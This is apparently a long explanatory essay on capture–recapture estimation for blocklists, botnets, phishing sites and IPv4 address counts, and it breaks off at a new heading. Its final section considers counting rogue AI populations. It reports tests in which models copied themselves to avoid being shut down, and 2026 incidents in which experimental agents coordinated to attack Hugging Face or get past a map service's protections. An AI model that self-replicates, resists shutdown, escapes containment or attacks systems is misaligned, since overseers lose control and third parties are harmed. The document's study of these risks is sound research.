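A population of 40,000 could produce the same overlap if each list mainly covers a different kind of abuse. Suppose 20,000 addresses send spam and another 20,000 try to guess passwords. The first list has 9,900 spammers and 100 password guessers, and the second has 100 spammers and 9,900 password guessers. If the lists are random samples within each group, they share about 50 addresses from each group, or about 100 in all. The estimate would be 25 times too high.

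Timing can have a similar effect. Suppose 100,000 addresses are malicious at any one time, but only a tenth of those active in January are still active in June. If the first list contains 10,000 addresses from January, 1,000 of them are still active in June. A second list that covers a tenth of the June population then includes 100 of those 1,000.

The lists may also describe the same threat differently. One compiler may record a full web address and another only the domain name or the server's IP address. If the population is 100,000 and the lists really share 1,000 members, an analyst who recognises only a tenth of the matches will again find 100.

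### How little blocklists overlap

Metcalf and Spring (2015), in *Blacklist Ecosystem Analysis*, compared 18 lists of domain names and 67 lists of IP addresses over the 15 months to June 2014. Of the 30.8 million different domain names, 96.2% were on only one list, as were 82.5% of the 121.9 million different IP addresses.

Late listing explains little of the gap for domain names. If compilers often listed the same names months apart, a longer comparison would find more overlap, but in an earlier phase of the study, 95.7% of names were on only one list over three months and 96.6% over a full year. Delays matter more in short comparisons. *A different cup of TI?*, a study of two paid services, found that the few entries they shared appeared in the second service an average of one month after the first.

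Metcalf and Spring also tested whether some matches were missed because lists described the same server in different ways. One server can host 10,000 domains, so two compilers could each list a different half and share no entries. They therefore replaced each IP address with all the domain names it hosted and compared the lists again. This revealed only one clear case of two lists tracking the same servers; those lists overlapped by more than 99% after the change. Across 11 lists, 77% of the resulting domains were still on only one list.

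The remaining explanations are specialisation and a very large population. Metcalf and Spring favour specialisation, in which each compiler follows a particular kind of attack, with a particular detection method, from a particular position on the network. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2018), where both worked, repeat this explanation and cite conversations and case studies as evidence.

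Li and colleagues' results fit this view. They sorted their feeds by type of threat and collected data from December 2017 to July 2018. Of the addresses that scanned networks for weaknesses, 73% were on only one of the nine scanning feeds. The share was 88% for repeated password guessing and over 97% for malware servers, botnets, spam and attempts to exploit software flaws. A machine that scans the whole internet will eventually reach many honeypots, while a server that controls one family of malware may be visible only to people who study that family.

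Their spam feeds show how much specialisation can distort an estimate. A paid service listed 543,583 addresses, of which no more than about 815 were on any other spam feed. Another feed listed 328,258 addresses that users had reported for abusing mail servers. Because the overlap is so small, the two-list estimate is at least 219 million spam addresses. But 79% of the paid service's addresses could not be reached over the internet when it listed them or in the week before, so they could not have been sending mail. Li and colleagues suggest that the service deliberately lists address ranges that criminals own, whether or not they are in use. Removing the unreachable addresses lowers the estimate to about 47 million. This still assumes that the remaining addresses had an ordinary chance of being reported for abusing mail servers.

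Metcalf and Spring recommend extending capture–recapture to estimate how complete blocklists are, but applying Chao's formula to their data suggests this would be hard. The formula estimates a population's minimum size from the numbers of members seen exactly once and exactly twice. On Metcalf and Spring's lists, 100,532,890 addresses appear once and 10,412,833 appear twice, which gives a minimum of about 607 million malicious addresses. That is about half of the roughly 1.2 billion addresses that Zander, Andrew and Armitage (2017), in *Collaborative and Privacy-Preserving Estimation of IP Address Space Utilisation*, estimate were in use at the end of 2014.

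The figure of 607 million is not a reliable minimum. Chao's formula allows for some tigers being harder to photograph than others, but assumes that a tiger that is easy to photograph on one night is not unusually hard to photograph on the next. Specialised blocklists break this assumption, since an address that is easy for one compiler to find may be very hard for another to find. In the example with 40,000 spammers and password guessers, the formula puts the minimum at almost two million.

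Sorting the lists by type of threat before comparing them would help, but compilers do not agree on the types. *Blocklist Babel*, which collected more than 13.5 million different records from 2,093 free blocklists over six months, found low overlap and no common set of labels. Many entries may also be harmless. Kührer, Rossow and Holz (2014) examined 19 malware blocklists and found many parked domains, which are registered names with no real site behind them. Such entries inflate the estimate if they are on only one list, as false names did in the lists of the dead.

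### Feeds that copy one another

Copying has the opposite effect. Suppose there are one million malicious addresses and two lists of 10,000, and the compiler of the second list copies 2,000 entries from the first. The other 8,000 are a random sample and include 80 more matches. The overlap is then 2,080, which gives an estimate of about 48,000, less than a twentieth of the true number.

Metcalf and Spring looked for copying by comparing the dates on which lists added the same entry. If two compilers work separately and at the same speed, each should be first about half the time, and the average difference between their dates should be close to zero. Among pairs of lists with more than 1,000 shared entries, the average differed clearly from zero in 17 of 21 pairs of domain lists and 648 of 859 pairs of address lists, even under an extremely strict test. Those 17 pairs of domain lists account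 for 68% of the names on more than one list.

A consistent delay does not prove copying, because a compiler with better sensors would also tend to be first. The test can also miss copying, since there is no delay if two compilers buy the same data from a third and publish it on the same day.

Li and colleagues found a suspicious overlap between two password-guessing feeds. Dangerrulez had 10,142 addresses, and 93% of them were also among the 542,167 on Badips SSH. Badips published 88% of the shared addresses first, which is evidence against Badips copying from Dangerrulez, but Dangerrulez could have copied from Badips. The two feeds give an estimate of about 583,000 addresses, while the nine feeds in the category listed 760,263. The nine cover a somewhat wider range of attacks, which may explain part of the difference.

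An analyst can avoid the most obvious copying by excluding any merged list that contains another list in the analysis. Li and colleagues did this before comparing lists, but their paid aggregator drew on more than a hundred sources, and its suppliers may have shared data.

### Counting addresses and counting machines

Most blocklists record addresses, but researchers often want to count infected machines. Many internet providers change a customer's address from time to time, so one machine may use dozens in a month.

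Suppose that 1,000 infected machines each take a new address every day for ten days and no address is used twice, so they use 10,000 addresses in all. Two observers each detect a random tenth of the infected machines every day and record their addresses. Each observer's list has about 1,000 addresses, and about 100 addresses appear on both lists. The estimate is therefore 10,000, which is the correct number of addresses but ten times the number of machines.

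If the observers could recognise the machines themselves, for example from a serial number in the malware, each machine would have a 65% chance of being on a given list by the tenth day. Each list would have about 651 machines, the overlap would be about 424, and the estimate would be 1,000.

Counting addresses can also underestimate the number of infected machines, because offices, homes and mobile networks often put many machines behind one address. If the 1,000 infected machines were in 100 offices with one address each, a list of their addresses would have at most 100 entries. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address* (2020) detects such sharing by finding several users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, on the same address at the same time. This gives a minimum for the number of people a blocklist entry affects.

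Changing addresses also create false matches. A provider may give an address to one infected machine in March and to another in May, and an analyst who finds it on two lists will count a recapture even though the compilers saw different machines. In Metcalf and Spring's earlier data, 26% of addresses appeared on more than one list over three months, and 34% did over a year. Domain names, which do not pass between customers in this way, showed no such increase over the longer period. Metcalf and Spring estimated the genuine overlap in their later data at between 4.8% and 17.5% of addresses.

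Counting addresses can be a poor way to count machines, even within a single network. Zander and colleagues cite a study that repeatedly probed a million addresses belonging to one internet provider. Only 15% were in use at any given time, but 75% appeared to be in use at some point during the study, so a count over the whole period was five times the count at a given moment.

### The Conficker botnet

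A botnet is a group of infected machines that a criminal can control remotely. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, created one of the best-known botnets. Weaver (2010), in *A Probabilistic Population Study of the Conficker-C Botnet*, estimated how many machines infected with one version of the worm were active each hour, rather than how many IP addresses they had used.

Machines infected with this version contacted internet addresses to find other infected machines. An observer who monitors a known share of the internet's addresses receives some of these requests. Weaver used the worm's communication rules to work out how often a single infected machine should appear to such an observer, allowing for differences between networks and between hours of the day.

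Suppose, for simplicity, that each active machine sends 500 requests an hour to random addresses and the observer monitors 1% of all addresses. The observer should receive an average of five requests an hour from each machine. If two million arrive in an hour, about 400,000 machines are active, regardless of how many source addresses the requests came from.

The worm's known behaviour replaces a second list here, and because every machine runs the same code, the machines are more alike than people or tigers are. However, the accuracy of the result depends on the assumed rate being right. If the machines in the example really send 250 requests an hour, there are 800,000 of them. In *Hierarchical Models for Indirect Observation in Botnet Population Estimation*, a thesis proposal from the same year, Weaver treats the machines as hidden behind their addresses. A later article, *Visualizing and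 Modeling the Scanning Behavior of the Conficker Botnet* (2015), warns that tests of malware in controlled settings leave out the many ways people use their computers.

The observer must also be able to recognise Conficker traffic. CAIDA, a research centre that monitors traffic to a large block of unused addresses, counted just under 400,000 apparent hosts per hour before the number peaked on 17 March 2009. It attributes this background level to other traffic that its detection rule misclassified as Conficker. An estimate that included these hosts would show a large botnet before that date even if no machine had started searching for others.

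### Phishing scams and their short lives

A phishing site imitates a bank or another trusted organisation to steal passwords. Phishers often hide their pages on other people's machines and vary the web addresses to get past filters, so a single fraud can produce many list entries that look unrelated.

In *Fishing for phishes* (2007), Weaver and Collins grouped phishing attempts that were similar in several ways into "scams", and counted blocks of 256 neighbouring IP addresses instead of single addresses. Using two major phishing reports over 80 days, they estimated that the reports captured about 40% of all scams and about 80% of the address blocks involved.

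Coverage is higher for blocks because a block counts as found if a report includes any scam in it. If every block held three scams and the reports captured each with a 40% chance, they would include 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of the blocks. A provider deciding which networks to watch could reasonably use the figure for blocks, but anyone counting frauds needs the figure for scams. The estimate for scams rises if the researchers split one scam into several and falls if they combine unrelated scams. The researchers also had only two reports, and they would have needed a third to test whether the reports were independent.

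Short-lived sites cause another problem. A site that disappears before the second sample cannot be recaptured, which makes the estimate too high, as with the rough sleepers who moved away. Collecting both lists continuously over the same months avoids this, because every site then exists during both samples. But a site that lasts ten days still has more chances to be discovered than one that lasts a day.

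Suppose 10,000 sites appear in a month, 8,000 for one day and 2,000 for ten days, and each of two list compilers has a 5% chance per day of finding any site that is online. The chance of being on a given list is 5% for the one-day sites and 40% for the ten-day sites. Each list has about 1,200 sites, and 342 are on both. The estimate is therefore about 4,230, less than half the true number, and most of the sites it misses lasted one day.

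Blocklists can shorten a site's life. If the hosting company removes a site as soon as one compiler lists it, the second compiler has little time to find it. The blocklist then works like the death register in the drug studies, and the small overlap between the lists makes the estimate too high. To separate this effect from the others, an analyst would need to know when each site went online, when each compiler found it and when it disappeared.

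### Websites as traps for robots

A web robot is a program that visits web pages automatically, for example to build a search engine's index. In *Estimating The Web Robot Population*, Sun and Giles (2010) treated each robot as an animal and each website as a trap, with the site's access log as the record of captures. They used maximum likelihood, which finds the population size that makes the observed pattern of visits most probable.

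They estimated that web robots used 780,760 IP addresses and 3,860 identifiable User-Agent strings, the names that programs give when they request a page. Neither figure is the number of robots, because a search company can run one robot from thousands of addresses, and unrelated people can run copies of the same program under the same name. The second figure would also leave out robots that give the name of an ordinary browser.

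The model also assumes that robots move around the web at random. Large search engines' robots visit most sites, so they would appear in many of the logs and make the overlap larger than random visits would. A robot that only compares air fares might appear in none of the logs. Both effects make the estimate too low.

### A check on the number of addresses in use

For some questions, the address itself is the right unit to count. IPv4, the internet's older addressing system, has about 4.3 billion addresses, and by the early 2010s the registries had handed out nearly all of them. Many were idle, and counting those could help people judge how urgently networks needed to move to the newer system, IPv6.

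The usual way to count the internet addresses in use was to send each address a short message, or ping, and count the replies. Firewalls block many pings, so this method misses a large share of the addresses in use. To correct for this, one group multiplied its 2007 ping count of 112 million by 1.86, which gave an estimate of about 208 million.

In *Estimating IPv4 address space usage with capture-recapture* (2013), Zander, Andrew and Armitage combined pings with network traffic and server logs, and estimated that at least 950 to 1,090 million addresses were in use. The ghosts in the title of their next study, *Capturing Ghosts* (2014), are active addresses that no source has recorded. The researchers estimated that 1.1 to 1.2 billion addresses were in use in mid-2014, while their sources had recorded 750 million.

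The 2017 article used nine sources, including two kinds of probe, edits to Wikipedia, suspected spam senders, online game players and Netflix customers. Together they had recorded 842 million addresses by the end of 2014. Log-linear models estimated a total of 1,167 million, and a latent-class model with seven groups estimated 1,239 million. The sources had therefore recorded about 70% of the addresses. They had recorded about 95% of the blocks of 256 addresses, a difference in the same direction as in the phishing study.

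Most pairs of sources were positively dependent, so a two-list estimate would usually have been too low. The two kinds of probe tended to find the same servers, and most of the sources that recorded home users also overlapped heavily. The two models handle this dependence differently, so the 6% gap between their estimates is reassuring, although both relied on the same data.

Companies such as Netflix would not normally hand over their customers' IP addresses. Zander and colleagues solved this with encryption that gives the same result whichever key is applied first. Each party treats an address as a number, raises it to a secret power and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime number. For example, with a prime of 23 and secret powers of 3 and 7, applying 3 first turns the number 5 into 10 and then 14, while applying 7 first turns it into 17 and then 14. Once every party has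 encrypted every list, an address that appears on several lists has the same code on each, so anyone can count the shared addresses, but nobody can recover another party's addresses.

With secure settings, encrypting a billion addresses took about three days on one processor core. To save time, the parties can use a rule that selects the same random addresses from every list, so that a 10% sample of each list also contains about 10% of every overlap. With samples of 1% or more, the estimate was usually within 2% of that from the complete lists. The method works because an IP address is written the same way in every source. It would fail on names spelled differently in different sources, since encryption turns even a small difference into an unrelated code.

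The researchers also compared their estimates with figures from the operators of seven networks, which ranged from about 4,000 to about 131,000 addresses. The estimates were much closer to the operators' figures than the number of recorded addresses was, in some cases ten times closer. They were closest for the two networks whose operators knew exactly how many different addresses had been in use over the year. Most of the other operators knew only the peak number in use at one time, which is normally lower than the total for the year.

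This is stronger support than any of the blocklist comparisons provide, but the conditions were favourable. At least five sources recorded substantial numbers of addresses in each network, and they all recorded the same thing, that an address was in use. The estimates also leave out devices that no source could record, such as a firewalled printer that never sends traffic to the internet.

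## Why the lists alone cannot confirm an estimate

The researchers who estimated how many IPv4 addresses were in use could ask network operators for the real numbers. Investigators of hidden populations rarely have such a source, and they often judge an estimate by how well the model behind it fits the recorded overlaps between lists. A good fit is weak evidence that the total is right, because estimating how many people are missing from every list requires an added assumption that the same lists cannot test.

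### One set of counts, three totals

Suppose three lists, A, B and C, name 657 different people. Of these, 27 are on all three lists. Each pair of lists shares 63 people who are not on the third, and each list has 147 people who are on neither of the others.

List C has 300 people. Of these, 27 are on both A and B, 63 are on A only, 63 are on B only, and 147 are on neither. The odds ratio for A and B in this group is

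(27 × 147) / (63 × 63) = 1,

so among people on list C, being on A does not change the odds of being on B. Among people off list C, 63 are on both A and B, 147 are on A only, 147 are on B only, and an unknown number d are on neither. Their odds ratio is

(63 × d) / (147 × 147) = d / 343.

The usual assumption, that there is no three-list interaction, makes the two odds ratios equal. Then d is 343 and the total is 1,000. However, the counts do not require the ratios to be equal. If the ratio among people on list C is F times the ratio among people off it, then d = 343 / F:

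| Interaction factor F | Dark figure | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 172 | about 829 |
| 1 | 343 | 1,000 |
| ½ | 686 | 1,343 |

All three versions reproduce the seven counts exactly. They disagree only about people whom nobody recorded.

*Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) describes a family of other assumptions that would supply the missing number. One is that as many people are on an odd number of lists as on an even number, counting zero as even. Here 468 people are on one or three lists and 189 are on two, so 279 must be on none, and the total is 936. This assumption would hold if, for example, one list were independent of the others and included exactly half the population.

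### Why more data does not help

The general proof, in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021), writes the probability of the data as the product of two probabilities, one for the number of people recorded and one for how they divide among the patterns. Let p₀ be the chance that a person appears on no list. The division among the patterns depends only on the people recorded, so it contains no information about p₀. The number recorded depends on both N and p₀, and one number cannot determine two unknowns. A population of 829 with a p₀ of 21% and a population of 1,343 with a p₀ of 51% would both put about 657 people on the lists.

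Binette and Steorts prove that larger lists cannot solve this problem. Suppose some method gave the right total in every sufficiently large population. Take two populations whose listed members are divided among the patterns in the same proportions, but which have different values of p₀, the probability of being on no list. Let both grow until each has, say, 657,000 people on the lists. The two sets of records then have exactly the same probabilities, so the method cannot distinguish the two populations. But one has about 829,000 members and the other about 1,343,000, so the method is wrong for at least one of them. A method can work only for a restricted set of populations in which a fixed rule, called the identifying assumption, gives p₀ from the recorded patterns.

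Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse this assumption with the rest of the model. A log-linear model that leaves out the interaction between A and B restricts the counts it can produce, so a bad fit can show that the interaction was wrongly left out. A model that leaves out only the three-list interaction fits any seven positive counts perfectly. A test of fit can therefore reject a bad description of the people on the lists, but it can't show whether the same description holds for the people who are on none of them.

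### Members who are hard or impossible to find

The simplest failure is a group that no list can reach, such as rough sleepers who never use the shelter or the clinic, because their number has no effect on any of the counts. The same difficulty arises even when everybody has some chance of being found. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) shows that different distributions of capture chances can produce the same data from populations of different sizes. Saying that the estimate covers only the observable part of the population therefore does not remove the difficulty, though analysts often give this answer, as *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) points out.

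Suppose that cameras run for four nights and photograph 650 animals, 280 of them on one night, 180 on two, 120 on three and 70 on all four. Two quite different populations would produce these numbers on average:

- 853 animals, of which three quarters have a 25% chance of being photographed each night and the rest have a 75% chance
- 1,280 animals whose nightly chances vary smoothly around an average of 25%, with many close to zero.

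The cameras miss 203 animals in the first population and 630 in the second. The smooth curve in the second population is a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between zero and one.

The proportions match because the shares of animals seen once, twice, three times and four times depend only on the population averages of p, p², p³ and p⁴, where p is an animal's nightly chance of being seen. In the second population, each of these averages is two thirds of its value in the first. For example, the average of p is 0.25 instead of 0.375, and the average of p² is 0.125 instead of 0.1875. All four shares are therefore a third smaller, and their ratios remain 28:18:12:7.

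The data still support a minimum population size. Chao's lower bound, multiplied by ¾ because there were only four nights, gives at least 163 missed animals and a total of at least 813, which is smaller than both populations.

The 28:18:12:7 example comes from a debate about how serious the problem is. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, proved that the total is identifiable if the analyst knows which family the distribution of capture chances belongs to. Three occasions are enough for a beta distribution, and at least 2m are needed for a population made up of m groups, each with its own chance. Link accepted the proof but did not find it very reassuring. Four nights are enough to estimate the total under either a two-group model or a beta model, but the two totals differ by 50%. Analysts usually choose a family for convenience, and the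 data give no reason to prefer either of these two.

The problem remains even if we assume that no animal is very elusive. In another of Link's examples, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once in six sessions. Two models give identical data, but one implies 22 unseen animals for every 100 seen and the other 15. In a third example, two common smooth distributions give almost identical data over five sessions, with expected proportions that differ by about one part in a thousand, but they imply 83 and 156 unseen animals per 100 seen.

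A similar limit applies to the latent-class models that researchers use for war deaths. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove that four lists can support only two hidden groups if the groups' chances of appearing on each list are otherwise unrestricted, although counting unknowns would allow three. With more groups than the lists can support, the prior partly determines the estimated total, even when the lists are very long. Their counterexample uses groups whose members have the same chance of appearing on every list, so the limit may be less strict for populations where that cannot happen.

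Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, objected that Link had considered only the part of the probability that concerns the people already recorded. They argued that one can overcome the problem by using the complete probability, which also includes how many people the lists recorded. The complete model does formally distinguish between populations, but in practice it adds only one observation, the number recorded. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues note that, on its own, this number fits best with a population in which nobody is missing, and only slightly worse with a wide range of larger populations.

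Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, propose estimating only the number of members whose chance of capture exceeds a chosen threshold. They find that these estimates vary much less than direct estimates of the full population, and are often closer to its true size. Readers still need to know whom the threshold excludes.

### Testing one list against the others

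Investigators can make some checks without outside data. In an internal consistency test, for example, they treat one list as a complete population of known size and estimate that size from the other lists. Hook and Regal developed this test for estimates of disease.

Binette and Steorts tested estimates on modern slavery data by treating the people on one list as a population of known size. In the UK data, for instance, local authorities listed 94 potential victims. Charities had also recorded 18 of them, and the police or National Crime Agency 21, with two people on both of those lists. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is therefore 18 × 21 / 2 = 189, about twice the true number.

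They ran 11 such tests on British, Dutch and Australian lists, using four methods that draw on all the remaining lists, and left one Dutch test out of the averages because its lists had no overlap. Converted from the logarithms in which they report them, the results are:

| Method | Median estimate | Typical error, as a factor | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise log-linear model with bootstrap | 14% too low | 1.9 | 90% |
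| All lists independent | 24% too low | 1.7 | 88% |
| Average over many log-linear models | 20% too low | 1.8 | 80% |
| Latent classes | 39% too low | 2.1 | 60% |

Binette and Steorts call these results "highly encouraging", mainly because the intervals' lower ends were nearly always below the truth. That supports using the lower end as a cautious minimum. The results support the central estimates less strongly, since these were typically off by close to a factor of two. Each method also had only about ten tests, so one more miss would lower its coverage by roughly ten percentage points.

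A perfect test result would not confirm the estimate either. In the three-list example, list C has 300 people, of whom 90 are on list A, 90 are on list B and 27 are on both. The test estimates the size of list C as 90 × 90 / 27 = 300, which is exactly right. It gives the same answer for lists A and B, and all three results are the same whether the population is 829, 1,000 or 1,343. The test uses only people found by at least one organisation, so it cannot show how the rest of the population differs from them.

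Another check is whether small changes to the data move the estimate. Binette and Steorts put the UK records in random order and repeated the analysis as each one was added. With a few records more or fewer than the actual 2,744, the stepwise method's interval widened to about 4 to 12 times the number of known victims. A tiny change in the significance threshold also widened the interval, from 10,000–15,000 to 10,000–30,000. This instability is a good reason to distrust a narrow interval. The latent-class estimates were stable in the same exercise, but the latent-class method had done worst in the internal tests.

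### How large the error can be

Binette and Steorts also derived a formula for the error that a wrong identifying assumption causes. It applies to every method that would find the right total in a large population if the interaction among all the lists were absent:

(estimate − N) / N = p₀ × (F − 1).

Here F is the dark figure produced by the assumption, divided by the true dark figure. With three lists, it is the interaction factor in the earlier table. If F is ½ and p₀ is 51%, the estimate is about 26% too low, giving 1,000 for a population of 1,343. The formula also applies to two lists. When the shelter referred its guests to the clinic, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator gave a dark figure of 210 instead of 710, so F was about 0.30. With 71% of the population on neither list, the error is 0.71 × (0.30 − 1), or about −50%.

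The error in the estimate therefore depends on how much of the population the lists have missed. If F is 2, the estimate is 10% too high when the lists miss a tenth of the population, and 80% too high when they miss four fifths.

Binette and Steorts use the formula to study heterogeneity. In one of their examples, people's chances of appearing on a list follow a beta distribution with an average of about 11%. Two lists together record 20% of the population, and the estimate is only 56% of the true total. Adding a third list of the same kind raises the estimate to 82% of the true total, by the same formula. They also compare studies with different numbers of lists that all miss about three quarters of the population. Moving from two lists to three reduces the error considerably, but moving from three to six hardly changes it. With three or more lists, heterogeneity can also make the estimate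 too high, so an investigator cannot safely treat it as a minimum.

### Reporting a range of assumptions

An investigator who cannot test an assumption can do a sensitivity analysis, which means varying the assumption and reporting how the estimated total changes. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues give a worked example with the Kosovo data.

The standard assumption, that there is no four-way interaction among the lists, gives an estimate of 16,941 deaths, with a 95% interval of 5,304 to 28,579. The analysts found this assumption hard to defend because, with four lists, it concerns ratios of odds ratios, which are hard to relate to how the organisations worked. They preferred to assume that the American Bar Association (ABA) and Human Rights Watch lists were independent, because both organisations had interviewed widely in similar areas and neither had deliberately sought or avoided witnesses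 who had spoken to another project. This assumption gives an estimate of 9,691 deaths from the same 15 counts, which is 43% lower.

They then asked what would happen if the assumption were somewhat wrong. Human Rights Watch chose regions based on reported abuses, so the victims it recorded may have been more likely than others to appear on the ABA list.

| Odds of being on the ABA list for victims on the Human Rights Watch list, relative to other victims | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
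|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,691 | 8,074 to 11,308 |
| 1.11 | 10,534 | 8,738 to 12,330 |
| 1.25 | 11,588 | 9,568 to 13,607 |
| 1.43 | 12,942 | 10,636 to 15,249 |

The relative odds would have to be almost 2 for the estimate to reach 16,941. The Kosovo Memory Book's count of 9,790 is closest to the first row, but without the register we could not have told from the table which row was most accurate.

The range is useful only if someone can defend its limits. With two lists, a person who knows the organisations may be able to judge whether the odds could plausibly double. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues doubt that anyone could judge even the likely direction of the interaction under the standard assumption with four or more lists. In the spina bifida study, which had three lists, Regal and Hook found it more believable that two particular lists were independent than that there was no three-list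 interaction.

The same proportional error in the dark figure changes the total less when the sources have already recorded more of the population. If the true dark figure could be anywhere from half to double the published one, the UK slavery estimate of 11,313 becomes a range of about 7,000 to 19,900, much wider than the published interval of 9,889 to 13,063. For internet addresses, the log-linear estimate of 1,167 million becomes a range of about 1.0 to 1.5 billion, which is much narrower in relative terms because the sources had already recorded most of the addresses.

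Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues think researchers should publish no estimate if no assumption is defensible. They also call for new assumptions that people can understand and justify. Three years later, *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) still described the need for a general framework with a plausible identifying assumption.

### An old dispute

The question of whether to publish an estimate that depends on an untestable assumption is almost two centuries old. In the 1820s, de Keverberg objected to Quetelet's plan to replace a full census with a sample, and Laplace's figures show the strength of that objection. Laplace assumed that the ratio of births to inhabitants in the communities he sampled, 0.0353, was the same in the rest of France. If the ratio elsewhere had been 0.030, a million births a year would have meant about 33 million people instead of 28.3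 million. Sampling more communities of the same kind would have repeated the error.

The argument for Quetelet's approach was that a full census is slow and expensive. Officials could reduce the risk of error by sampling towns and villages of many different kinds, and they could check the estimate by counting the remaining communities. Someone estimating the number of heroin users or unreported deaths usually cannot make such a count.

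The modern criticism began in 1999, when the statistician Richard Cormack challenged the use of capture–recapture in epidemiology, taking a measles epidemic as his example. He had helped develop the log-linear models that many of these studies used. Binette and Steorts quote his judgement that many of the estimates were "not scientifically justified by the underlying data". The best argument for this view is that a published interval appears to cover all the error, although it leaves out uncertainty about the assumption that may matter most. A count of known cases, presented as a minimum, does not include an estimate of the unknown ones.

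Hook and Regal defended the method and published recommendations for presenting and evaluating its results. The best argument for their position is that if a health department publishes only its known cases, many readers will plan as if there were no others, which is almost certainly a worse guess than an imperfect estimate. Internal consistency tests also let researchers discard methods that fail even on populations of known size.

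Cormack's objection is decisive against a single estimate whose identifying assumption nobody has defended, but much weaker against a minimum reported with a range of totals, each tied to a stated assumption about how the lists arose. According to Binette and Steorts, the later dispute over the UK slavery estimate went almost the same way, with simulations instead of the measles data.

### The cases compared

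Only an outside check gives direct evidence about the people missing from every list. In the table, overlap means the share of recorded members who are on at least two lists, unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Unit counted | Control over sampling | Size of overlap | Assumption most at risk | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigers in India, 2022 | Tigers over a year old | High: teams placed the cameras | About 32 pictures per tiger photographed | That density follows habitat in the same way where there are no cameras | None for the national total |
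| Killings in Kosovo, 1999 | People killed | Little: analysts took over existing lists | 27% of 4,400 | No interaction among all four lists | Name-by-name register |
| War deaths in Peru, 2003 study | People killed or missing | Little, except for the commission's own testimonies | 15% of 24,692, but 2% for Shining Path's victims | Homogeneity | Census comparison for one department |
| War deaths in Gaza, to June 2024 | People killed by injury | None | 12% of 29,271 | Independence of the hospital and survey lists | Household survey |
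| Heroin and crack users in England, 2009–10 | People using the drugs | None | 14% of 192,551 | Independence, because services refer people to each other | Drug deaths and treatment surveys |
| Modern slavery in the UK, 2013 | Potential victims | None | 9% of 2,744 | Which interactions are absent | None |
| Internet blocklists, to June 2014 | Domain names and IP addresses | None | 4% of names, 18% of addresses | Homogeneity, because compilers specialise | None for the total |
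| IPv4 addresses in use, 2014 | IP addresses | Partial: researchers sent some of the probes | Heavy between most sources | That some source can reach every device | Operators' figures for seven networks |

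## Could detection channels count rogue AI systems?

A rogue AI population is a group of AI systems that copy themselves and obtain computing power without human control. Nobody could supply an independent count of one, so an investigator would have to estimate its size from detection channels, which are separate sources of sightings such as cloud companies' records, decoy servers and victims' reports.

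### Whether there is anything to count

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (9 October 2026), Oliver Sourbut writes that AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and broken out of environments meant to contain them. He describes full escape, which a rogue population would require, as still hypothetical.

Most of the evidence that AI systems could sustain themselves comes from tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the threat in November 2024, and the forum post *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots* quotes its conclusion that there "don't seem to be decisive barriers" to rogue agents multiplying on a large scale. *RepliBench*, an early set of tests from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, divided the task into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), running them on new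 computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to that computing power. In 15 of the 20 task families, the best of seven models had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this was true in only 9 families. The institute did not test the process from start to finish.

Newer tests come closer to the whole process. Xudong Pan of Fudan University and his colleagues found that 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that medium-sized models could do many of the individual tasks but struggled to complete the entire process reliably, though they did copy themselves across a simplified test network. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could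 hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) also quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the company's post. These experiments are evidence of what models can do under favourable conditions, but they do not show that any system has kept itself running on the open internet.

The incidents of 2026 involved many agents but no known self-sustaining population. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI was running in an experiment. They found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents stopped at once on 12 July, probably because something external ended their runs, and the attack died down. *We found a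 Chinese fleet* (2026), by Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, describes a large group of agents on the cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent that tried to get around a map service's protections. According to Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*, Tencent confirmed that the agents came from its evaluations of other companies' models.

An agent called Skynet fits the definition more closely. The security company Symantec caught it with a decoy server in the summer. It takes over exposed AI services, uses them to mine cryptocurrency at their owners' expense, and searches for more services to take over. Its instructions allow up to 100,000 steps without human approval. However, TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* makes clear that people built it to steal for them, so it would belong to a rogue population only if they could no longer control it.

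Other definitions would give very different counts. Rowan Howard-Jones, who co-led the Tencent investigation, roughly defines rogue behaviour as acting outside the bounds of a task, which would include most of the agents in these incidents. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) counts agents that still send their earnings to the people who released them, if nobody controls them any more.

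Ånestrand's scenario, a variation on *AI 2027*, has about 100,000 rogue instances by November 2026, a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. These numbers are assumptions about how fast such systems would spread, not measurements. Neither the scenario nor the investigations of the 2026 incidents include a capture–recapture estimate of a rogue population.

### A running instance, a copy of the weights or a group

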